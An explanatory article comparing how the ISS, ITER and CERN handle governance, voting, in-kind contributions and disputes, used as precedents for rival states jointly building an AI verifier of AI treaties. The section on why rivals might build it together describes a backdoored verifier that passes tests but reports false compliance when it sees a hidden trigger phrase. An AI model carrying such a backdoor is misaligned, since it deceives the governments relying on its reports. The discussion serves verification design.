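# How rival powers run technical facilities together: the ISS, ITER, CERN and the case of a shared AI verifier

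## What are these facilities, and what would a shared AI verifier be?

Rival states sometimes build and run large technical facilities together. The best-known examples are the International Space Station (ISS) and ITER. The ISS is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that the United States and Russia operate with Europe, Japan and Canada. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, and its members include the United States, Russia and China. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, is usually listed with them, although it qualifies only with a caveat. The governments involved wrote detailed rules on who decides, who pays, who works there and who may keep technology to themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 strained those rules in a way their drafters probably did not plan for.

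This record is relevant to people who study AI agreements because, if states ever agree to limit AI development, each will want to know whether the others comply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the governments of the United States and China would check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. One possible answer is an AI system that both sides trust to read secret evidence and report the result. Rivals have little experience building such a system together, so the ISS and ITER are among the closer precedents.

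### The International Space Station

The station began as an American project for American allies. In 1984 President Ronald Reagan invited friendly countries to join it, and in 1988 the United States, Canada, Japan and a group of European states signed a first agreement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the partners invited Russia to join on 6 December 1993, and it accepted eleven days later. They cited Russia's experience of long missions, above all on its own station, Mir, as their reason in the preamble to the *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998). Fifteen states signed this treaty, usually called the Intergovernmental Agreement, in Washington on 29 January 1998. NASA, the American space agency, says a new agreement was needed largely because of the decision to bring Russia in. The first module was launched from Baikonur in Kazakhstan ten months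 after the signing.

The agreement has five parties, called Partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada, and the European governments acting as one. They did not create a separate legal entity. Each Partner builds and owns its modules, registers them as its own space objects, and keeps legal jurisdiction over them. It also keeps jurisdiction over its nationals anywhere on board, so a Russian cosmonaut in an American module remains under Russian jurisdiction. The United States leads overall management and coordination. NASA describes two more layers beneath the treaty: bilateral memoranda between itself and each of the other agencies, and barter contracts through which the Partners trade their rights and duties.

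Crews have lived on the station for more than 25 years. The American and Russian segments depend on each other, and at least one person from each country must always be aboard to operate them, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030*, a news report of July 2026. That month the head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, extended Russia's commitment to the station from 2028 through 2030. The office of a Russian deputy prime minister said the two countries had also worked out a joint programme for ending flights late in 2030, The Moscow Times reported in *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Cost figures are rough because each Partner pays for its own share and counts costs differently. The European Space Agency's old estimate was €100 billion for development, assembly and about a decade of running.

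### ITER

ITER goes back to the Geneva summit of November 1985, late in the Cold War, where Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, endorsed international work on fusion, the process that powers the sun. Long design work followed under the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, and the parties concluded the founding treaty in 2006. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) has seven parties: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Each is a Member, meaning it has a vote in the organisation's governing council.

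ITER's legal form is nearly the opposite of the space station's. Its treaty set up an international organisation that can sign contracts, hold property and go to court in its own name. The director-general and staff may not take instructions from any government. The organisation is building a single machine and will operate it. The site is in France, which is the host state. Euratom must provide the site support and has the separate title of Host Party.

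Rivals joined ITER because each would receive all of its results for only a share of its cost. The ITER Organization's *ITER Members* explains that Europe carries 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and each of the other six Members about 9.1 per cent, yet every Member is entitled to all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates. Members make most of their payment through in-kind contributions, which are components, services or seconded staff provided in place of money. About nine-tenths of the payment arrives as finished components, systems or buildings, which Members order from their own industry through national bodies called Domestic Agencies. Because most of the spending happens inside seven separate economies, nobody can give a firm total price for ITER, but estimates commonly start at around €20 billion.

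Partners that contribute hardware instead of money also have to send advanced equipment across borders, and these transfers are subject to export controls. These are national laws that forbid the transfer of sensitive goods, software or technical data to foreigners, or require a license for it. They bind a country's companies and laboratories even when its government has promised to cooperate.

The sixth of the nine modules that will form ITER's ring-shaped reactor chamber went into its pit in July 2026, according to *ITER's Vacuum Vessel comes together* by Fusion for Energy, the European Domestic Agency. The last of the core components reached the site in early October. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, in *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, gives 2034 for the first experiments with hydrogen and deuterium. It gives 2039 for the deuterium–tritium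 fuel that is meant to yield substantial fusion power, four years later than the 2016 schedule. Russia remains a Member despite European Union sanctions, which Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes as a dilemma for Brussels. The United Kingdom lost its place for reasons unrelated to rivalry, when it left Euratom after Brexit.

### CERN

Twelve European states, including France and West Germany, signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, eight years after the end of the Second World War. Today 25 member states run CERN, all of them European except Israel (CERN, *Our Member States*). They pay in proportion to national income and vote in the CERN Council, which makes all the important decisions. CERN gave its annual budget as about 1.2 billion Swiss francs in a 2024 presentation. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider, stopped on 29 June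 2026 for a four-year rebuild, according to the Russian news agency TASS (*Большой адронный коллайдер официально завершил научную работу*, 2026).

Russia has never been a member state of CERN. Soviet physicists had contacts with the laboratory from 1964 and a first cooperation agreement from 1967, and CERN made the country an Observer in 1991, according to CERN's *Russian Federation (Observer status suspended)*. An Observer can attend the open sessions of the Council but cannot vote. Institutes from a non-member state take part in experiments under a cooperation agreement, a renewable treaty that usually lasts five years. The United States is an Observer with a cooperation agreement, China has only an agreement, and none of the three countries has ever had a vote at CERN.

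Of the three large facilities, rivals jointly run only the space station and ITER. CERN is instead the clearest case of exclusion. About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before the invasion, including several hundred from an international institute on Russian soil. CERN suspended Russia's Observer status in March 2022 and let the cooperation agreement lapse on 30 November 2024 (*CERN ceases cooperation with Russia*, Physics Today, 2024). This shows how members can end cooperation with a non-member they had come to rely on. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when one owner wants to remove another, and people who cite CERN as a model for cooperation between great powers tend to confuse the two situations.

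### Four smaller cases

Several smaller institutions fill gaps that the big three leave.

- The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, dates from 1972. Scientific bodies from the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries founded it to study problems such as energy supply, which both blocs shared.
- Two science centres, one in Moscow and one in Kyiv, grew out of the Soviet collapse. Western governments, Japan and the successor states used them to pay former weapons scientists for civilian research. The Moscow centre even financed three Russian research projects for an accelerator at CERN.
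- SESAME, in Jordan, is a synchrotron, a ring in which fast electrons give off intense light, including X-rays, for studying materials. Its members include Israel, Iran and the Palestinian Authority.
- The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, is an intergovernmental organisation that Russia hosts and mainly funds. CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)* puts its membership at 18 states, Physics Today at 16. CERN kept its agreement with JINR when it ended the one with Russia, so many of the scientists mentioned above could stay.

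### What an AI verifier would do

An AI verifier is an AI system that examines evidence, some of it secret, and reports to rival states whether they are keeping an agreement. No two states are known to have built one.

Suppose two governments agree that neither country will train any AI model with more than a set amount of computing. Each has data-centre records that show which chips ran, for how long, on which job and with how much power, which would settle whether it has complied. Neither will show its records to the other, because they would also reveal what its companies and armed forces are working on. An AI verifier would read both sets of records, report to both governments only whether each country had exceeded the limit, and keep nothing it had read.

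The nearest published design, from researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, is for private data in general. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) starts from an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to learn who is richer without disclosing their wealth. In its scheme, the parties first agree on a model, the exact instruction it will receive, the form the inputs may take and a short list of permitted answers. They then enter their secret data, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the system releases only $y = F(x_1, x_2)$, where $F$ is the question they agreed to ask. In the treaty example, the secret inputs are the two sets of records, and $y$ is a yes or a no for each state. The short list provides much of the protection, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. Even a model rigged to pass on secrets could pass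 on very little through its answers.

The scheme needs a model that is competent and honest enough for the task and retains nothing between uses. The parties must also fix the model's input and output channels in advance and be able to check them. Shumailov and colleagues admit that present technology only partly meets these conditions, and that the resulting guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proof.

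The parties should use cryptography for precise calculations on tidy numbers, but compliance evidence is unlikely to be so tidy. It might include work logs, purchase contracts and engineers' notes, which a person or an AI has to read and understand. A language model can in principle run under encryption, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds for each token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Duddu and He instead ran models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that outside software cannot read and that issues a signed statement of which program is running inside. Their prototype answered questions about one party's private document, found what several parties' private lists had in common and searched a private database. Its performance on unrelated tasks fell by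 less than six percentage points.

That takes the idea beyond a proposal, but it is still far from a treaty. Duddu and He did not test their system on compliance evidence. They also assume that every party trusts the chip's maker, and give Intel and Nvidia as examples. Two hospitals might accept that assumption, but a Chinese ministry seems unlikely to, because both companies are American.

### Why rivals might build it together

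Every other part of the system raises the same suspicion. If the United States built the whole verifier and offered it to China, Chinese officials would have to worry that it secretly sent their records to Washington. They would also have to worry about its judgement, since an engineer could train a model to behave perfectly in tests but answer "not exceeded" whenever American records contained a certain harmless-looking phrase. American officials would fear the same of a Chinese verifier. Examining the finished model would only partly reassure either side. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has already vetted the model for such backdoors, and they list checking a model's behaviour as an open problem.

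The obvious alternative is a neutral builder or operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows for one. It uses "Verifier" to mean the body that does the checking, either a government agency or a third party, and an AI verifier would be a tool that body uses. But the two rivals would have to agree on who counts as neutral, and few neutral countries have the skill to build a frontier AI system without American or Chinese chips, models or staff.

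Joint development is attractive because each government can watch the verifier being built. If its own engineers helped choose the training data, followed the training and inspected the hardware, a government has grounds for trust that no later inspection could fully provide. But the people who help build a verifier will also know best how to deceive it, and they will go home to the governments it is supposed to check. The space station and ITER never faced this problem in the same form.

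## Who decides when the partners disagree?

The space station, ITER and CERN all try first for consensus, meaning a decision made without a formal vote or any objection. If a partner objects, NASA may decide for the station, although it cannot make Russia carry out the decision on Russian modules. ITER's Members then vote with unequal weights, except on a long list of matters that any one of them can block. CERN's member states have one vote each and usually decide by majority.

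Any rule for settling disagreements involves a trade-off. *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, a survey by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the common view that when more states must agree, decisions are harder to reach but fewer states can be overridden. Rivals have more to fear from being overridden than allies do, so one would expect them to accept slow decisions in return for a veto. The ISS and ITER mostly fit this expectation, though their vetoes take very different forms.

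The drafters wrote the rules mainly for disagreements about what to do next. An AI verifier would more often lead to disagreements about facts, such as whether a data centre ran a forbidden training job. Two disputes aboard the ISS, one over a tourist and one over an air leak, give some idea of how the rules cope with such disagreements.

### The space station

The station's founding treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement of 1998, contains little on deadlock. Article 7 sets consensus as the goal in the joint management bodies. It puts the United States in charge of overall management and system engineering, and of setting overall safety requirements. Each of the other partners manages its own programme and may decide alone on design matters that concern only its own hardware and that the joint documents do not cover. NASA's memoranda with the other four partners cover what happens when consensus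 fails.

The most relevant agreement here is the memorandum of understanding between NASA and the Russian Space Agency, the forerunner of Roscosmos. It has separate rules for designing the International Space Station and for running it.

A Space Station Control Board chaired by NASA controls the technical requirements, the order of assembly and the interfaces where modules connect. The chair must make every effort to reach consensus but may decide without it. Russia can then appeal to a committee with one American and one Russian co-chair, who decide together. Until they settle the appeal, Russia need not carry out the board's decision on Russian elements, while NASA may go ahead on American ones. The co-chairs have equal standing, so there is no tie-breaker. If they never agree, each side can keep building its own elements as it wants, but the two halves still have to fit together where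 they connect.

The Multilateral Coordination Board, on which all five agencies sit, is responsible for running the station. A NASA representative chairs this board too. A dispute moves through it roughly as follows.

1. A lower panel, such as the one for operations, tries to settle the issue by consensus. If it fails, it passes the issue to the board.
2. The board also tries for consensus.
3. If the board cannot agree within the time required, the chair may decide alone.
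4. A Partner that still objects may ask for consultations. Until these resolve the issue, it has the right not to carry out the decision on its own elements.

Officials designated by the two agency heads consult first, then the agency heads themselves, and after that the matter goes to governments. Under the Intergovernmental Agreement, a government must promptly accept another's request for talks, but a dispute goes to conciliation, mediation or arbitration only if the Partners concerned agree. Neither document sets a deadline for the talks, so a Partner determined not to comply could prolong them for a very long time.

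Under Article 18.5 of the memorandum, decisions go ahead during consultations unless NASA and the Russian agency agree otherwise. This fits badly with Article 8, which gives the objector a right to hold back. The most sensible reading is probably that the programme as a whole proceeds and the objector holds back only on its own hardware. The drafters did not spell this out, so either side would have grounds to argue its case.

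The chair also cannot decide issues that are "not primarily technical or programmatic in nature", which the two agencies took to include political ones. Their examples are the use of the station by outsiders and whether a planned use is peaceful. The Partners can only consult each other on these issues. The memorandum does not specify who decides whether an issue is technical or political. This seems a serious gap, because a Partner that expects to lose a technical ruling has an incentive to call the issue political.

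The panels for crew selection, medical certification and experiments on human subjects decide by consensus, with no casting vote, and the crew panel's chair rotates among the agencies. The board cannot take away rights that a Partner holds under the memorandum. NASA has close to a veto over the station's growth, because a Partner needs an agreement with NASA before adding new capability. NASA also decides in an emergency in orbit if the partners have no procedure ready and no time to agree on one, but it must still follow steps agreed in advance.

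NASA's casting vote is therefore weaker than it looks. It lets the United States keep the programme moving when Canada, Japan or Europe is undecided, and it probably settles many small matters that nobody wants to escalate. But it has little effect against a Partner that feels strongly and owns the hardware involved. That is presumably why Russia, which had run its own station for years, could accept an American chair.

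### ITER

A right to hold back on one's own part makes less sense for a reactor, because the seven Members are building a single machine that belongs to one organisation. A magnet is useless if its maker follows a different drawing. Article 6 of the ITER treaty, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, contains no such right. The parties instead separated decisions that one Member may block from those a majority may take.

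The Council needs unanimity for:

- appointing, replacing or extending the term of the director-general, and setting the staff rules, the main management structure and the size of the staff;
- the total budget, changes to the overall cost shares, loans and guarantees, and compensation arrangements when the organisation is liable for damage;
- admitting new Members, cooperating with outside states and bodies, and recommending amendments to the treaty;
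- policy on non-proliferation, and proposals to put equipment or technology on international export control lists;
- waivers of immunity, and any further powers the Council finds necessary;
- its own rules of procedure, including the voting weights.

The reference to further powers means that any Member can probably block the Council when it needs to claim a power nobody foresaw in 2006.

The Members must use their best efforts to reach consensus on everything else, and they vote if those efforts fail. These decisions cover the annual budget, the accounts, senior appointments below the director-general, supplementary technical documents and the rules on intellectual property. Euratom, as Host Party, must also agree to decisions on safety and licensing.

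The ITER treaty requires votes to reflect contributions, but the numbers are set in the ITER Council's rules of procedure. The April 2006 draft of those rules gives Euratom three votes during construction and each of the other six Members one. A proposal needs six of the nine votes to pass. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) includes this draft, which the negotiating parties had endorsed but could still refine before the ITER Council adopted it.

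Suppose the Council cannot agree on next year's budget, and the United States, Russia and China all vote against it. Euratom, India, Japan and South Korea vote in favour, which gives

$$3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6,$$

and the budget passes. Three of the world's most powerful states, voting together, have lost. If India joins them, the total falls to five and the budget fails. But if the Council is deciding the total budget for the whole construction phase, Russia can stop it without any help, and so can South Korea.

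When ITER begins operating, the voting weights change to six for Euratom, three each for Japan and the United States, and two each for China, India, South Korea and Russia. A proposal then needs eleven of the twenty votes and the support of at least four Members. Euratom, Japan and the United States have twelve votes between them but still need a fourth Member. Any five of the other six Members can pass a proposal without Euratom, because even the five with the fewest votes have $3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11$. Any four of them have at most ten votes, which is too few.

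| | Construction | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20, from at least four Members |
| Winning groups with Euratom | Euratom and any three others | Euratom and any three others |
| Winning groups without Euratom | All six others | Any five of the six others |
| Smallest groups that can block | Euratom and one other, or any four others | Euratom and two others, or any four others |

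Japan and the United States are each due to pay 13 per cent of the operating costs, compared with 10 per cent each for China, India, South Korea and Russia, and each gets an additional vote in return. On these numbers, the additional vote never changes a result, because a proposal passes if Euratom and any three other members support it, or if any five members support it without Euratom.

One can measure a Member's influence by counting how often its vote decides the result. The other six Members can each vote for or against, which makes $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns. During construction, Euratom's vote decides the result in 41 of them and each other Member's in 11. In the operation phase, the figures are 35 and 15. The count gives every pattern equal weight, although Members' alliances and habits make some more likely than others. It still shows that Euratom has far more influence than any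 other Member but cannot pass or block a proposal alone.

ITER's negotiators evidently wanted to prevent any Member from dominating the Council. Europe carries 45.6 per cent of the construction cost but has only a third of the votes. If votes had matched cost shares and a bare majority had been enough, Europe and any one other Member could have controlled the Council with nearly 55 per cent of the votes. The European Commission described the aim as respecting the Members' contributions without giving any one of them a predominant position.

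The draft also prevents the chair from having the kind of power NASA has on the ISS. The chair of the ITER Council does not represent a Member while serving, and the Member they came from may send someone else to speak and vote for it.

The largest quarrel in ITER's history came before any of these rules applied. By December 2003 the parties were deadlocked over whether to build at Cadarache in France or Rokkasho in Japan, and they did not settle the matter until June 2005. Europe got the site. In return it promised to back a Japanese candidate for director-general, to let Japanese suppliers provide parts of the European share worth about a tenth of the construction cost, and to accept more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. Europe and Japan also agreed to put €339 million each into joint research in Japan. The deal worked because one side could be compensated for giving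 up the site, but it is hard to imagine a similar bargain over a technical question such as whether a weld is sound.

ITER's Members usually have an answer to such technical questions from people with some independence before they vote. The director-general, who is independent of the governments, is responsible for the quality and fitness of components and decides whether a task is complete. According to the ITER Organization's *Governance*, the Council also has a science and technology committee, whose members are chosen for their technical qualifications and experience. The committee only advises, and the Council may disregard it.

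### CERN

CERN's founders were rebuilding European science together, and they chose voting rules that suited states that did not expect to be enemies. Each member state has one vote, although the largest economies pay many times what the smallest do. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a simple majority is enough to decide a matter unless the convention requires more. CERN's rules of procedure (2023) list the exceptions.

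| Majority | Votes needed if all 25 states vote | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states present and voting | 13 | Anything without a special rule |
| Two-thirds of states present and voting | 17 | The budget |
| Two-thirds of all member states | 17 | New programmes, the director-general, the scale of contributions, cooperation agreements, Observer status, ending a state's membership for breach of its obligations |
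| All member states | 25 | New member states, amendments to the convention |

The two kinds of two-thirds majority require different numbers of votes when states abstain. If five of the 25 abstain, fourteen votes can adopt the budget, but a new director-general still needs seventeen. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against the candidate, but does not count against the budget. The quorum is thirteen states, so in theory seven could decide ordinary business for all 25.

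The Council has several ways of avoiding narrow results. It can require consensus for major decisions, and it does so when it admits an associate member, a state with a lesser form of membership. If the Finance Committee does not recommend a proposal that needs its backing, the Council discusses the proposal, sends it back, and can vote only after the committee has reconsidered it. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its combined contributions for the current and previous years. The other states can restore the vote by a two-thirds majority if the failure to pay was beyond that state's control.

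None of this is evidence that rivals would accept majority rule. Russia was an Observer at CERN and never had a vote, so the member states could decide on CERN's ties with Russia without asking it. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) required only a simple majority for a June 2022 resolution on the agreement with JINR, the institute at Dubna. A government considering joining a shared verifier would want to know whether it would have a vote, as Russia does at ITER, or only observer status, as Russia had at CERN.

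### A tourist on the station

In early 2001 the Russian agency, then called Rosaviakosmos, planned to take Dennis Tito, an American businessman, to the station as a paying passenger on a Soyuz spacecraft. The other four Partners objected. The Multilateral Coordination Board's *Decision Paper on Russian Aviation and Space Agency (Rosaviakosmos) request* (2001) records concerns that Tito had not completed the training required by draft crew guidelines, that the station would be too busy during his visit to have a non-professional aboard, and that the agencies had not dealt adequately with legal and administrative issues.

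On 20 April, after meetings that had gone on since January, Russia formally asked the board for an exemption. The NASA chair sent the request to the crew panel, which works only by consensus, and the board met on 23 and 24 April to consider the panel's recommendation. The board approved the flight unanimously, representatives of all five agencies signed, and Tito flew four days later.

The approval came with conditions. Tito, who had not trained for the modules outside the Russian segment, would have only limited access to them. He would take more safety training, and he and the Russian agency accepted terms on conduct and liability. NASA restricted the resident crew's work during the visit to health and safety, maintenance, other essential operations and a minimum of experiments. The crew panel had to finish its criteria for all categories of crew, including passengers, and submit them to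 the board by June. The board claimed only that these steps would reduce "some of the added risk".

The chair could in principle have refused. But Russia owned the Soyuz and the modules where Tito would mostly stay, and the memorandum lists the Soyuz as a Russian element. If NASA had ruled against the flight, Russia could have asked for consultations and argued that it need not apply the ruling to its own spacecraft in the meantime. Even if that argument was wrong, NASA would have had difficulty stopping a Soyuz launch in Kazakhstan. NASA's practical leverage was over its own modules, and most of the restrictions applied there.

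The partners hardly disputed any facts in this case, so it doesn't show that they could settle a factual dispute. Russia signed a paper acknowledging that Tito had no training on the other Partners' modules. The partners disagreed about how much risk was acceptable, and on that they could compromise. Tito could fly but stay mostly on one side of the station, and the crew could work but do less. The standard they were arguing over was still a draft, which made it easier for each side to believe it was right. Setting a date for the final criteria was probably the most useful thing the board did, because it meant a rule would be in place before any argument over the next passenger.

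### The air leak

A harder test began in 2019, when air started leaking slowly from the Russian segment through a short tunnel between the Zvezda service module and a docking port. Crews found and sealed cracks, but the leak continued, and engineers in Moscow and Houston disagreed about its cause and how dangerous it was. Bob Cabana, a former astronaut who chaired NASA's advisory committee on the station, described the two positions at a public meeting in November 2024. Russian engineers thought small vibrations had fatigued the metal, and did not consider a catastrophic failure realistic. NASA's engineers suspected a combination of causes, including pressure, mechanical stress and the properties of the material, and feared that the tunnel could fail catastrophically. Cabana said neither side had been able to prove its view to the other's satisfaction.

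Two months earlier, NASA's inspector general had reported that the agencies planned to shut the hatch to the tunnel permanently if the leak became too bad, but had not agreed on what leak rate would require this. The partners had also lacked an agreed standard in Tito's case.

The safety rules do not resolve this. Under Article 10 of NASA's memorandum with the Russian agency, Russia certifies that its segment is safe, using documents and processes both sides have agreed on, and NASA certifies that the station as a whole is safe. Each side must give the other the safety information it needs for its reviews. The article does not cover a case in which NASA understands that information and still disbelieves the Russian certificate. It also does not provide for an outside body to examine the metal and make a decision binding on both sides.

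NASA's power to decide in an emergency is of limited use against a leak that goes on for years, because engineers have plenty of time to consult. NASA could have taken the matter to the Multilateral Coordination Board and had its chair rule that the danger was real. That ruling would have decided what the partners should do without giving Russian engineers any reason to change their minds, and Russia could have declined to apply it to a Russian module while consultations went on.

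While cosmonauts had the tunnel open, the crew closed a hatch between the Russian and American segments, so that a sudden failure on one side would be less likely to kill everyone on the other. Russia kept using the tunnel, which its engineers thought was safe, and NASA took the precaution its own engineers wanted, without the two agencies having to agree about the cracks. The dispute did not stop Roscosmos from agreeing in July 2026 to stay through 2030, two years beyond its earlier commitment.

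This is a reasonable way to handle a disagreement, but it depends on each side having its own modules and a hatch that can be closed between them, so that each can act on its own reading of the evidence. The right not to implement works for the same reason. A shared finding about a data centre can't be divided in this way. If American engineers conclude that the verifier has misread a set of Chinese power records and Chinese engineers disagree, each government can keep its own opinion, but they lose the common answer that the system was built to provide. Voting would not help much either, since two parties can only agree or tie. The two governments would have to settle, before any dispute arose, what would count as proof and what the verifier should report when neither side can supply it.

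## Why do partners pay in components, and what does that cost?

Votes at ITER reflect contributions, but only about a tenth of what the Members contribute is money. The Russian and American governments, for example, each pay factories in their own country to make parts, which are then assembled in France.

### From a package to a payment

ITER's negotiators had to price a machine nobody had built. They divided it into packages and agreed a value for each in a unit of account tied to the US dollar of January 1989, so that inflation and exchange rates would not keep changing the shares. The ITER treaty, printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes it easier to move a package from one Member to another than to change the overall shares, which requires unanimity. The Members concerned must still consent to a move, so the Council cannot make one Member take over another's difficult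 package.

Each Member's Domestic Agency then takes charge of its packages. It signs a procurement arrangement with the ITER Organization, which sets the technical specification. According to the ITER Organization, these agencies have their own staff and budgets and contract directly with industry. When the work passes agreed milestones, the Member receives credit towards its share.

Suppose a set of magnets has an agreed value of 100 units, and the factory charges the equivalent of 150. The Member still gets credit for 100, and its taxpayers pay the other 50. If the factory does the job for 80, the Member keeps the difference. This gives every government a reason to watch its own suppliers. It also means two Members with the same 9.1 per cent share may have spent very different sums. Late changes to the common design are awkward because they raise the factory's bill through no fault of the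 Member that pays it.

### What the Members get for it

A Member that sent only cash would receive the same scientific results, but its companies would not learn how to build a fusion reactor. The ITER Organization says Members supply components so that industry in every Member gains this knowledge and is ready for the next step, a prototype that produces electricity on an industrial scale.

Russia's experience suggests that the benefit is real. Alexei Likhachev, head of the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom, said in November 2026 that Russia had restored its superconductor industry to work on ITER. Юрьева reports in *Лихачев оценил готовность реакторного комплекса ИТЭР в 85%* that he described the magnet coil Russia delivered as the largest superconducting system ever made there. He has an interest in praising the project, but tens of kilometres of Russian superconductor did reach the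 site.

Paying in components also has a political attraction that does not appear in the treaty. Legislatures would rather pay for jobs at home than send money abroad, presumably even more so when a rival would share control of the money.

Several Members make the same kind of part because each wants the know-how. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped reactor chamber, and Europe made five. Europe and Japan both built the large D-shaped magnets that surround the vessel. One factory could probably have made all nine sectors more cheaply, since only one workforce would have had to learn the job, but then only one Member would have gained the know-how.

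### A leak and misshapen edges

The most expensive lesson about paying in components began with a piece of ITER's thermal shield that arrived in 2020. The shield protects the magnets, which operate at minus 269°C, from heat. It is made of metal panels about 20 mm thick, with cooling pipes running across them. Helium tests found a leak in one piece in November 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by ITER engineers Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, dates the discovery to December and counts three leaks, all in panels around openings in the side of the vessel.

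Assembly continued during the investigation. In May 2022 workers lowered the first complete module, consisting of a vessel sector, its shield and two magnets, into the reactor pit. That month a preliminary analysis pointed to stress corrosion cracking, in which metal under tension cracks when exposed to a corrosive chemical. Bending and welding had left the pipes under tension, and the chemical was chloride residue. The design of the pipe attachment had made it impossible to wash all the chloride away, according to the ITER Organization's *Machine assembly*.

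The pipes that leaked belonged to a group only about one kilometre long. About 23 kilometres of other piping had not leaked, but by September 2022 engineers had found cracks there too, mostly less than 0.3 mm deep. ITER decided to replace all of the piping because, once a module is complete, its shield sits between the vessel and the magnets, where nobody can reach it for repairs.

Separately, the first three vessel sectors to arrive, all Korean, had misshapen edges. A factory welds each sector together from four segments, and welding distorts steel. ITER planned to join the sectors with an automatic welder working in a narrow groove, but the welder could not follow edges that varied so much in thickness and position. In some places the tools would have hit the vessel.

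The engineers first planned to correct the edges in the pit, partly with custom-made joining plates, but they had too little room to work. Since the module had to come out anyway for repairs to the shield's pipes, they decided to repair its edges outside the pit too. They expected to lose about three years by taking the module apart, but judged this better than sealing a known risk inside the reactor. They lifted it out in July 2023, and dismantling it took about another six months, according to CHIP's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026).

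An Indian contractor, INOX-CVA, removed the old pipes from the first shield panels, machined away 2 mm of the metal beneath them and welded on new pipes. Because the heat might warp the panels, ITER had replacements for two sets made at the same time. Some panels had also stood in humid air at a port after a customs inspection, and they arrived at the repairer with spots of corrosion. Their heat-reflecting silver coating was thinner than the specification required. ITER stopped using silver and polished the bare steel instead, which works nearly as well.

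Welders added metal where the edges of the vessel sectors fell short, in places through the full 60 mm thickness of the plate. Portable milling machines designed for this job then cut the edges to shape. Noh and colleagues conclude that the factories should have machined the edges only after all the welding that could distort them.

Reassembly began in September 2024, and the first two repaired modules entered the pit in April and June 2025. ITER needed almost three years to get back to one installed module. The engineers took most of a year to get from the first leak to a full diagnosis, even though nobody had hidden these faults, as someone might in a part for an AI verifier.

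Noh and colleagues do not give the cost of the repairs. When ITER announced that it would replace the pipes, its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, said only that "time always costs money", according to World Nuclear News' *ITER to replace 23km of cooling pipes on thermal shield panels*. INOX-CVA worked on the repair under contract to the ITER Organization, according to the organisation's *Thermal shield repair*. South Korea had supplied the shield, but the common budget paid for the repair unless the organisation recovered the money from the supplier. Under the rules, the Member that makes a part pays for any overrun, but all the Members can end up paying for a fault found after delivery.

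### The schedule and the bill

ITER was behind schedule long before anyone found a crack. The first target date for producing plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, was 2018. It later became 2020, and in 2016 the Council moved it to December 2025. The repairs made that date impossible, and in June 2024 Barabaschi proposed a new baseline, the plan of scope, schedule and cost used to measure a project's progress.

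| | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | December 2025, as a brief low-energy test | Dropped as a separate stage |
| Start of research | After further assembly | 2034 |
| Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

ITER's new baseline delays the milestones it shares with the old one by three or four years, which is long for a project that began construction in 2010. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* overstates the slip by comparing the test planned for 2025 with the research planned for 2034. The 2025 plan was for a short run of an unfinished machine, which Barabaschi called "rather symbolic", and ITER would then have spent years adding the missing parts. The new plan starts with a more complete reactor and 27 months of experiments.

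The faults were one of several causes of the delay. A presentation by Alain Becoulet of the ITER Organization lists late deliveries, poor quality, trouble with the regulator, the pandemic and "unrealistic plans". Nobody can say how much of the delay came from events and how much from a schedule that ITER could never have met.

Barabaschi put the additional cost at €5 billion, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, has since warned that Europe's Domestic Agency failed to track the new legal, technical and financial risks, which could jeopardise the EU's contribution, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*.

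In 2018 the same auditors found that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion, or 82 per cent, since 2010 (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors’ concerns*, 2018). That implies a starting point of about €6 billion, which looks like Europe's part rather than the price of the whole reactor. Anyone who adds up published overruns for ITER is likely to count some money twice and miss other money.

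Since 2024 the work has gone better. The Council endorsed the "overall approach" of the new baseline in November of that year but asked for lower risks and costs, and for a division into phases with checkpoints. The first phase runs to the end of 2028, according to the ITER Organization's *36th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). The project tracks itself with two ratios:

$$\text{schedule index} = \frac{\text{value of work done}}{\text{value of work planned}}, \qquad \text{cost index} = \frac{\text{value of work done}}{\text{actual cost}}$$

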